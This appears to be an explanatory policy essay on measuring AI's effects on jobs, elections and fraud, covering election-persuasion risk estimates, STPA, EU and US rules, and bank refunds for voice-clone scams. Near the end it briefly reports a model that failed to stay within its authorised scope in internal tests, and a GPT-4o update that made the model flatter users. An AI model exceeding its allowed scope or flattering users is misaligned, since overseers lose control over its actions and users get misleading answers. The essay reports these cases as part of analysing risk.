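An effect large enough to decide an election can be too small to measure. Suppose five million people vote in a state, and a campaign's chatbots talk to 4% of them, or 200,000. If one in 50 of those people switches from one candidate to the other, 4,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 8,000, or 0.16 percentage points. That would decide a very close race, but a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Polls and counts of deepfakes therefore could not reveal whether AI had changed a result, although this example is not evidence that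 it has.

### Comparing districts in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 give researchers more to compare, because all 435 seats in the House of Representatives were up for election on the same day. In principle, they could compare districts where campaigns used more and less AI, much as they compare occupations. But campaigns put most of their money into close races, so the districts with the most AI would probably also have the most advertising, the most volunteers and unusually high turnout. Researchers would first need to know which campaigns had used AI and how, and then separate its effect from the effects of these other factors.

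Such a study also takes time, because states need months to finish their records of who voted, and researchers must then match those records to surveys. Counts of deepfakes can appear within days, but the 2026 counts have the same gaps as those for 2024, and better tools make AI content harder to recognise. A low count in November 2026 would therefore be less reassuring than the same count in November 2024.

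### A near-perfect score on 600 prompts

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its models scored nearly perfectly on a set of 600 prompts testing whether they followed its election policies. Such a test can show the developer whether a new version is more willing than the last to help with election fraud, and Anthropic could run it months before anyone voted.

The score is much weaker evidence about the integrity of an election. A model with a perfect score on 600 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%. People who want to deceive voters may also write prompts that differ from those in the test, or ask for a harmless text and add the deception themselves, as phishers can.

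If one company's chatbot refuses to imitate an election official, a propagandist can download a model that doesn't refuse, and the first company's test score stays the same. Whether the imitation does any harm depends on how far it spreads, how quickly the real officials correct it and whether voters believe the correction. An election could therefore go well or badly whatever the major chatbots scored on the test.

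### Can the statistics warn in time?

Publication delays are short. The Stanford team's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), came out on 12 August with payroll data up to June. Fairlie and Wu published in September with data up to August. Recognising an effect and agreeing on its cause take longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about what caused it.

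Early effects are also small compared with total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would equal at most about 1.2% of the sample's initial employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, so nobody would have noticed the loss in the overall figure. The researchers could see it only because their records included age and occupation.

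The biggest gap is in data on who uses AI. Exposure scores describe what a model could do in an occupation, but one employer in that occupation may use it every day and another never. ADP removes firm names from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people. The Census Bureau's survey of AI use by firms does not go back before September 2023, so it has no baseline from before ChatGPT. The Bureau also changed the question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so answers from before and after that date are harder to compare.

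Some of these gaps are avoidable if people start collecting the right figures before the next change in technology or the next election:

| Question | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|
| Does AI reduce entry-level hiring? | Hires and departures by age and occupation, with AI use and remote work at the same firms |
| Do productivity gains reach customers? | Finished products and how much people use them, as well as output per worker |
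| Does AI campaigning change votes? | Which voters campaigns contact with AI, and the views of the same voters before and after |
| Does AI reduce trust in the news? | Repeated surveys of the same people, including people who do not use AI |

The wording of the questions has to stay the same throughout. It also helps to record where AI is used first. If an employer introduces it in some offices a year before others, or a campaign uses it in only some towns, the other offices or towns can serve as a comparison group, especially if the employer or campaign chooses the first places at random.

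Researchers should also decide in advance which years they will compare and how large a change would count as a warning. Fairlie and Wu found it difficult to choose a base year because the pandemic had badly disrupted the labour market, and the choice can make the same figures look like a crisis or a recovery. It is too late to collect a proper baseline from before ChatGPT's release. Surveys can still ask firms what AI they were using in 2022, but the answers will depend on what managers remember.

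## Combining the evidence in one risk assessment

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of these figures exist. It may have test scores, a trial or two, usage records from an older model and a few experts' guesses. These measure different things in different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. A risk assessment instead uses each piece of evidence for the part of the path to harm that it covers:

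1. Define the harm and describe the path from the model to it, step by step.
2. Name the evidence for each step and who holds it.
3. State how uncertain each estimate is, as a range where possible.
4. Compare the result with a level of risk chosen beforehand as tolerable.
5. Decide whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or find out more.
6. Write down which observations would reopen the decision.

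*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI practice with such procedures in older industries. It lists unresolved problems at every stage, including how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies in one model of a risk. The example below is therefore one possible approach, not a standard method.

### An election in eight months

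Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a country where 30 million people will vote in eight months. The harm would be a hidden sponsor using friendly chatbots to change enough votes to affect who wins. Persuasion alone would not count as harm, since all campaigns try to persuade voters.

| Step | Evidence | Weakest link | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model persuades people who talk to it | Randomised trials | Participants are paid to pay attention | Researchers and the developer |
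| A hidden sponsor gains access | Refusal tests, usage records | The sponsor can download another model | The developer, but nobody for downloaded models |
| Voters start talking to the chatbot | Advertising experiments | Response rates come from small campaigns | Platforms that sell the adverts |
| The effect lasts and changes votes | Follow-up surveys | Trials measure opinions on policies, not votes | Researchers and pollsters |
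| Nobody exposes the sponsor in time | Past incidents, scenario exercises | Unnoticed cases leave no record | Platforms, journalists and election authorities |

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They point out that most research covers only acceptance. In one experiment with 5,198 people, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and by about 5 points after five weeks. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI, so requiring chatbots to disclose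 that they are AI might not weaken their effect.

Getting voters to talk to the chatbot was much harder. Chen and colleagues advertised it on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers calculated that if each conversation raised support by 5 points, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 votes.

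That bottleneck applies to an outsider who has to recruit voters. The chatbot's own developer, or an intruder who secretly changed its instructions, could reach people who already consult it every day without advertising to them, so the 0.9% would be a poor guide to what either could do.

Cheaper tests cover even less of the path. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), AI models tried to persuade another model, o4-mini, which played a voter, to support or oppose a proposal. Using the same simulated voter each time lets researchers compare the persuaders, but not estimate how many people they would sway. Chen and colleagues also criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model's persuasion risk mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, because such ratings rarely match what changes minds.

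### What the sponsor could do without AI

A hidden sponsor could buy ordinary adverts instead, so the assessment also needs a counterfactual. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. They calculated the cost for adverts as

cost per persuaded voter = cost per viewing ÷ share of viewers persuaded = $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

To get the share, they took the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks and assumed only 1% of it would survive outside an experiment, because people there can ignore an advert. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7. For the chatbot, they assumed the whole effect would survive.

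Both assumptions favour the chatbot, so its price advantage may not exist. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods. But the experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models were more persuasive than expert humans in the trials described earlier.

The choice of comparison can also hide a growing risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's. Each release may then look only slightly riskier than the last, while the total risk keeps rising.

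### Multiplying four uncertain numbers

For the invented election, a rough estimate is

votes changed = voters who see an invitation × share who start talking × share persuaded in a trial × share of that effect that survives in real life

| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who see an invitation | 5 million | 20 million | Invented |
| Share who start talking | 0.3% | 3% | A guess around the 0.9% in the Meta campaign |
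| Share persuaded in a trial | 2% | 13% | See below |
| Share of the effect that survives | 1% | 60% | Lowest and highest expert estimates |
| Votes changed | 3 | 46,800 | The product of the four rows |

The 13% is Chen and colleagues' immediate effect. The 2% is what would remain if that effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' longest follow-up. The experts' estimates were about adverts, so applying them to a chatbot is another guess. The formula also counts every changed opinion as a changed vote, which probably makes the result too high.

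The high values are 4, 10, 6.5 and 60 times the low ones, so the highest product is 15,600 times the lowest. It is unlikely that all four numbers are at the same end of their ranges, provided the errors are independent. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the logarithm of each number follows a bell curve. Expressed in powers of ten, the widths of the ranges then combine as

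√(0.60² + 1.00² + 0.81² + 1.78²) ≈ 2.28

This gives a 90% range of about 27 to 5,200 votes. That is much narrower than 3 to 46,800, but the upper end is still about 190 times the lower end.

But the errors may not be independent. For example, a bitter campaign might make people both more willing to talk to a political chatbot and more likely to act on what it tells them. If all the errors went in the same direction, the 90% range would be the full 3 to 46,800.

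Suppose the developer and the election authority have agreed to tolerate at most a 5% chance that hidden chatbots change 10,000 votes or more. The chance is about 2% if the errors are independent and about 13% if they are fully correlated. Both assumptions are reasonable, but only the first would allow the developer to release the model, so the range is too wide to support a decision. If the agreed level were 100,000 votes, the chance would be below 5% under either assumption, and the developer could decide without knowing which one is correct.

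The calculation also shows that the most important missing fact is how much of the effect carries over to real life, so the developer should spend its remaining time on a field experiment to measure this. If the experiment showed that between 2% and 12% of the effect carries over, the 13% would fall to just under 5%. Learning that exactly 10 million voters would see the invitation would lower the 13% only to about 10%.

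### Who sets the tolerable level, and what reopens the decision

Some industries have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, a public agency sets the limit rather than the companies. Ziosi and colleagues cite its rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

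There is no comparable limit for changed votes, and the figure of 10,000 above is invented. Ziosi and colleagues also say it is unresolved how to add up different kinds of risk, such as manipulation and help with weapons, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

If the developer can't get the missing evidence before the election, it can look for an option that works reasonably well across many possible futures. People who plan for climate change and disasters use a formal version of this approach, called robust decision making. For example, the developer might verify the identity of anyone who runs a political chatbot on its model and limit how many conversations each account can hold. These measures would do little harm if the risk turned out to be small, and would help if it were large. Releasing the model for download would be a worse choice given this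 uncertainty, because the developer could not undo the release.

The developer should then list the signs that would reopen the decision, each tied to an assumption in the calculation:

- more than 3% of the people who see a political chatbot's advert start talking to it;
- a trial of the new model finds an effect larger than 13 points;
- usage records reveal many accounts running the same political instructions;
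- polls show a race so close that a few thousand votes could decide it.

Someone also needs to be assigned to watch for each sign. In this case the platform would have to report the first one, because the developer cannot see who views the adverts.

### When every organisation does its job

The calculation covers only one path, and the assessors may have missed others. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents, is a method for finding such paths, including ones that run between organisations.

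An incident on Washington state's ferries shows the kind of problem STPA is meant to find. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars would not start on arrival and blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. Leveson and Thomas point out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that no component had failed, as in the Mars Polar Lander crash. But here the parts belonged to two organisations that had no reason to compare their designs.

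STPA has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, including the information each controller gets back.
3. For each control action, look for circumstances in which taking it, omitting it or mistiming it would be unsafe.
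4. Work out how those circumstances could come about.

In the election example, the developer can suspend an account, the platform can remove an advert, and the election authority can warn the public. Suspending an account is unsafe if the developer does it too late, or if it shuts down a genuine voter helpline in the last week. The developer might act too late because its records contain polite conversations about tax and nothing that suggests a hidden sponsor. The platform knows that one buyer paid for all the adverts, but not what the chatbot told people. The election authority is told about neither the buyer nor the conversations. All three could follow their own rules and still not notice the sponsor. A test of the model would not reveal this gap in communication, but an agreement to share advertisers' identities within a day might fix it.

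*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a real public service. Starting from a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms, the researchers studied Avola, software that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. In workshops, city staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city, helped map the system around it. The workshops exposed possible hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, such as the software's performance deteriorating or people being unable to contest a wrongful decision. Only eight people took part, none of them Avola's developers, and the study identified ways the system could fail but did not measure how often it does.

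Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more. They helped develop the method, so their account needs independent support. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cautions that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. STPA also has a short record with AI. Leveson (2003) applied it to the organisations around a public water system, but *From Silos to Systems*, which contains a guideline for AI systems, came out only in 2024. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes its use on the most capable models as recent.

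STPA does not produce a probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random like worn parts, so giving each a failure rate can mislead. That warning fairly applies to the calculation above. STPA is more useful for finding paths to harm and repairing the links between organisations, while the multiplication helps with measurable steps, such as how many people answer an advert.

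### What EU law asks companies to assess

According to Emmerson and colleagues, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the Act defines them. The voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can do this. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code names, fits the election example well.

Developers who sign the Code must also look for risks beyond the four. The Code's examples include threats to democratic processes and economic security. Developers must also use information from outside the model, such as incident data, market analyses, forecasts and interviews. Ziosi and colleagues add that signatories must involve independent assessors under certain conditions and leave a safety margin for things like later improvements in the model. As written, these requirements are close to the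 procedure above.

In practice, developers can express their estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", and they largely decide for themselves which further risks are serious enough to examine. Job losses from ordinary office use may not count as a systemic risk, because the Act ties that term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers must give their reasons for releasing a model, but they send the full report to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a political or economic effect changed a decision.

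Under Article 27 of the Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers will have to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The city had already done the Dutch version of this assessment for Avola. De Troya and colleagues note that the Dutch version is meant to prompt reflection inside an organisation and is not a strict compliance check for outside auditors.

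The Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. But a political party is not a public body and does not normally provide public services, so a party that ran a persuasive chatbot would probably not have to do this assessment. The duty also does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

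Large platforms already have such a duty. *Regulation of Social Media and Elections in Europe* (2024) lists the Digital Services Act among at least seven EU laws that bear on social media in elections. The Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. These risks explicitly include effects on elections and public debate, but not on employment.

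The risk-assessment duty has affected at least one product. In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing risks such as addiction. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission opened another case in December 2024 over TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. This second case shows that regulators can question a political risk assessment, although opening a case does not establish that a company did anything wrong.

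When platforms published their first assessments in late 2024, civil society groups complained that the companies wrote too much about users' posts and too little about how platform design spread those posts, and that they gave few figures outsiders could check. The Act also requires yearly independent audits, but each platform chooses and pays its auditor. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same weakness in early audits of AI systems, where the developer often also set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

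### Voluntary frameworks and the decisions of 2026

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is even broader. It recommends that organisations map a system's effects on individuals, communities and society, which include political and economic effects. NIST's supplement on generative AI also draws attention to how people use and misuse the technology. But the framework is voluntary and lets each organisation choose how much risk to tolerate, so a company could follow it carefully, find a serious risk to an election and still release the model.

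Companies' own safety frameworks are narrower but more closely tied to decisions. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues find that the frameworks focus on dangers such as weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, and pay less systematic attention to how people will access and use the model. They also often lack the safety margin that the EU Code requires.

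Coverage of persuasion in these frameworks has changed. OpenAI rated o1 a medium persuasion risk in 2024, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. None of the major frameworks has a comparable threshold for unemployment.

The main decisions of 2026 were based on problems that tests of the model could reveal, rather than on risks from its social, political or economic context. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety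 tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

One framework does include market conditions, but as a reason to continue development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competitive pressure thus affects how much risk the company will accept, but the company does not measure it as a risk.

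Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In principle, that setting could be an election. Ziosi and colleagues question how well the method suits risks that are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, because a well-argued document may create false confidence when there are dangers nobody has thought of.

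### Vague paperwork and other people's choices

Critics of broad assessments worry that companies will fill them with statements nobody can check. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, similarly complain that work on responsible AI has mostly recorded what companies did and not how it affected people. They also explain that a company might prefer to be vague because documenting a weakness in its system gives regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors a guide to its faults, an exposure it can avoid by revealing little. The paper, from the Digital Trust Council, argues for independent certification, but its point about incentives holds whether or not certification is the right solution.

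These are good reasons to demand specific statements, and a broad assessment can include such statements. No later event can disprove a developer's claim that the risk to an election is "moderate", but a platform can check a prediction that between 0.3% and 3% of people will respond to a political chatbot's advert. However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a risk score can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. In the election example, the range of 27 to 5,200 votes rests partly on guesses, so the developer would have to publish those guesses with it.

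Even a formality can have some value. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that algorithm registers have a "disciplinary effect" on public bodies by prompting them to take stock of their systems and the risks. But specific questions still leave candid companies at a disadvantage. Removing that disadvantage would probably require audit laws that make every company answer the same questions and let outsiders check the answers.

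The other common objection is that developers would have to answer for things they do not control. An AI company does not sell the adverts, choose the candidates or decide how close the race is. It would be unfair to hold it responsible for the whole result, especially if the sponsor had used a competitor's model.

Whoever assesses a step need not be liable for it. The developer can be responsible for how persuasive its model is, who has access and what its records show, the platform for the adverts, and the election authority for its warnings. Somebody still has to combine the steps into one assessment, and the election authority may be better placed to do so than any company. If the platform refuses to share its figures, the developer can give that step a wide range and explain why. Leaving the step out would amount to assuming that the platform will always catch the sponsor.

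## What companies, governments and civil society can do beyond evaluation

The developer, the platform and the election authority in the last example could each reduce the danger without agreeing on its size. To help find such measures, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI system, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. In one example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The initial harm occurs if the emails get the criminal into the company's computers, and the wider effects follow if a foreign state buys the stolen information.

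Developers can act on the first two steps by changing the model or limiting who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the later steps adaptation, because they leave the model and its availability as they are:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. The manufacturer could keep its staff's contact details private, and courts could punish the criminal.
- Defence makes the attempt fail, for instance through software that warns staff about suspicious emails.
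- Remedy limits the damage once an attempt has succeeded. If the manufacturer keeps some false documents on its computers, the buyer won't know which ones to trust.

Their case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training. By one estimate, training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As training gets cheaper, there are more developers to supervise, and some of them will release models without safeguards. Restrictions on a model also affect honest users, such as a student who wants to learn about viruses.

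Bernardi and colleagues' framework helps people think of measures, but they make no claims about how well their examples would work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI risks, although plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature. Fraud is a good area for testing these measures because banks and police record how much money is lost.

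### A cloned voice asks for money

A scammer copies a young man's voice from a video he has posted online. The scammer then uses the copy to phone his grandmother, says he has been in a car accident, and asks her to send money at once and tell nobody. Several people could interrupt this plan at different points:

| Point of action | Measure | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the tool | Check that the speaker has agreed to the copying | Voice-cloning companies |
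| Use (avoidance) | Close accounts that collect stolen money; prosecute scammers | Banks and police |
| Success of the call (defence) | Call back on a known number; agree on a family password; delay unusual payments | Families and banks |
| Loss (remedy) | Refund the victim | Banks |

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies did not take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Consumer Reports' researchers could easily clone a voice from public recordings with those four products, which had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. A company could ask the speaker to read out a new sentence, which would stop a scammer who had only an old recording. But the scammer could then switch to a less careful company.

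Listening closely probably won't protect people from scam calls that use AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard 16 recordings of scam scripts, some read by humans and some by AI. They did little better than chance at telling which was which, though they were moderately to highly confident in their answers. The experiment was too small to measure the success rate precisely, but it gives little reason to rely on training people to recognise artificial voices.

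Recognising the voice may also matter less than resisting the caller's story. Heiding and colleagues (2026) asked 4,100 US adults about a call from a relative in distress, and up to 36.1% said they would comply or were unsure, according to TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*. The persuasiveness of the call mattered more than how human the voice sounded. These answers show what people think they would do, which may differ from what they would do in a panic.

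People who check a caller's identity in another way don't have to judge whether the voice is real. In 2024, a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who claimed to be the company's chief executive, and asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him. The caller couldn't answer. ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* reports similar advice from US authorities, who recommend hanging up, calling the relative on a number you already have, and agreeing on a private family phrase in advance. The Ferrari case shows that such a check can work, but it doesn't show how many grandparents would remember to use one when frightened.

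Reported losses from voice-clone distress calls are fairly small. They cost Americans just over $5 million in 2025, out of $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. Investment scams accounted for more than $632 million. The figures leave out victims who never reported the crime or didn't realise that AI was involved. Even so, they are a reason to favour measures at the point of payment, which can work whatever story the scammer tells.

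### When banks have to refund the victims

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule covers all such scams, so we can learn little from its results about scams that use cloned voices.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned a study of the rule's first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, a payment that the victim approves.) Average monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of all losses, up from 54%. Most of the remaining losses fell outside the rule, which does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, for example, or within its exceptions.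 By March 2026, firms had refunded 88% of the money lost within the rule's scope, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

The refund rule encouraged prevention as well as compensating victims. Before the rule, a bank whose customer collected stolen money generally owed the victim nothing. Now it owes half the refund, so it has a reason to look for accounts used this way. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that the rule was an important reason for their stronger checks, though not the only one.

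How much of the 21% fall the rule caused is harder to establish, because it applied to every firm at once and there was no control group. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which Frontier Economics takes as evidence that the rule helped. But firms that have an unusually bad year often do better the next year anyway. On the other hand, fraud might have increased without the rule, because more people were paying online and scammers were getting better AI tools. The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, attributes the whole fall to the policy, which goes further than the evaluation.

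Some scammers may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. The table shows how much this matters to the result.

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses | +73 |
| Extra costs to payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | 17 to 29 |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −4 to 8 |

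Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, since the estimate leaves out any growth in fraud that the rule prevented and the distress that victims were spared. But if the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, more than half of the measured fall in losses came from fraud moving abroad. A regulator that tracked only the scams covered by the rule would miss this shift.

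### Giving defenders a head start

Banks could adapt to fraud while it was happening. When a model has a new and dangerous ability, its developer can also delay wide access while others prepare. This is one purpose of staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend for the most capable systems.

Two companies limited access to their models' hacking abilities in 2026. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

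If defenders find and repair a software flaw during the restricted period, attackers who later get a similar model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the repair. Whether the period helps a hospital therefore depends on how quickly its IT department installs updates. If the developer sets a period of 90 days, a hospital that installs updates within a month will benefit, but one that takes six months will still be exposed when the period ends.

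The effect of these two restrictions is unknown because attacks that never happened leave no record, and no similar model was released straight to the public for comparison. The developer also chooses who counts as a defender, and large software companies are easier to choose than small hospitals. A competitor can end the defenders' head start at any time by releasing an equally capable model.

The problem is greater with open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that, at the current stage of their development, societies have a narrow window to prepare while the threats are still comparatively limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests using such a window to build AI systems that specialise in defence. This could help most where the strongest models stay ahead of those attackers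 can get, which nobody can guarantee.

### Letting outsiders in

Companies can also share usage records and other data that only they hold. Vetted researchers, working under strict privacy rules, could then repeat studies such as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of disempowering conversations, which so far depends on the company's own account.

Embedded evaluators would go further. These outside specialists work inside a company, where they can see unreleased models and how staff make decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later in September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported, but the accord has no legal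 force.

An embedded evaluator could find that staff had ignored a warning, as OpenAI's staff did when testers had doubts about the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Whether evaluators would also study effects on users or elections depends on what the company asks them to do. Their independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

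### Why competition weakens voluntary measures

A company that makes society safer usually gets little of the benefit. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites this as a reason companies and others invest too little in resilience. Suppose a consent check costs a voice-cloning company £2 million a year and prevents £5 million of fraud. Society gains a net £3 million, but the company's accounts show only the cost. If the scammers all move to a competitor's product, the company still pays £2 million without reducing fraud overall.

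Customers might reward careful companies, but they often can't tell which ones are careful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to offer good ones. Investors have similar trouble with AI companies. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

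Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification, which could help a hospital choose between two diagnostic systems. It would do less to prevent voice-cloning scams, because the victims are not the cloning company's customers and scammers would prefer an uncertified product.

Voluntary measures are also easy to reverse. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues list other examples, including Meta's closure of its Responsible AI team and Microsoft's elimination of its Ethics & Society division. A legal duty that applied to every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least within the country that imposed it.

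### What the new laws cover

Aviation has long had mandatory incident reporting, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, mandatory way to report AI failures in general. Some states now require reports from certain companies. The table covers three state laws and China's rules on human-like AI services.

| Law | Status | Main duties | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
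| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Models, company procedures and severe incidents |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026; yearly reports start in July 2027 | Have a procedure for users who mention suicide; report how often the service refers users to crisis help | Company procedures and some effects on individual users |
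| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety procedures; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Models, company procedures and severe incidents |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | In the December 2025 draft: watch for emotional dependence and remind users to take breaks | How individuals use the product |

None of these laws requires a company to measure whether its product has changed employment or trust in the news. Incident reports are badly suited for this because a gradual change, such as a slow fall in entry-level hiring, is not a single event that someone can report. The EU's rules on incidents and risk assessment cover somewhat more but have the gaps described earlier.

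China's rules come closest to addressing the human-interaction layer. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable customised human-like agents before the rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). This shows that the companies responded to the rules, but not that users became less lonely or dependent. Some users may have moved to other services or lost a companion they valued. A randomised trial of the break reminders could measure part of the rules' effect on users, and would be fairly cheap for a company to run.

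The American laws are too new to show whether incident reporting reduces harm. To interpret the number of reports, a state would also need to know how widely each company's system was used at the time.

Governments can directly study how society uses AI instead of relying on what companies send them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a programme at the UK AI Security Institute that studies real-world use of AI, including whether autonomous agents could cause financial instability. This programme suggests that Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far when they write that none of the national AI safety institutes is designed to examine systems already in use, though most of the institutes' work does concern the most capable models.

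### Helping people who cannot find work

A government can help unemployed graduates without first settling whether AI or remote work caused their problem, which gives employment policy an advantage over a risk assessment. The cause still matters for some measures. A tax on AI, for example, would do little if employers had stopped hiring juniors because nobody was in the office to train them.

The American evidence described earlier suggests that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. Unemployment insurance does little about this because it usually pays only people who have lost a job. Governments could reach people who were never hired by subsidising apprenticeships or first jobs, or by extending income support to new graduates who are looking for work.

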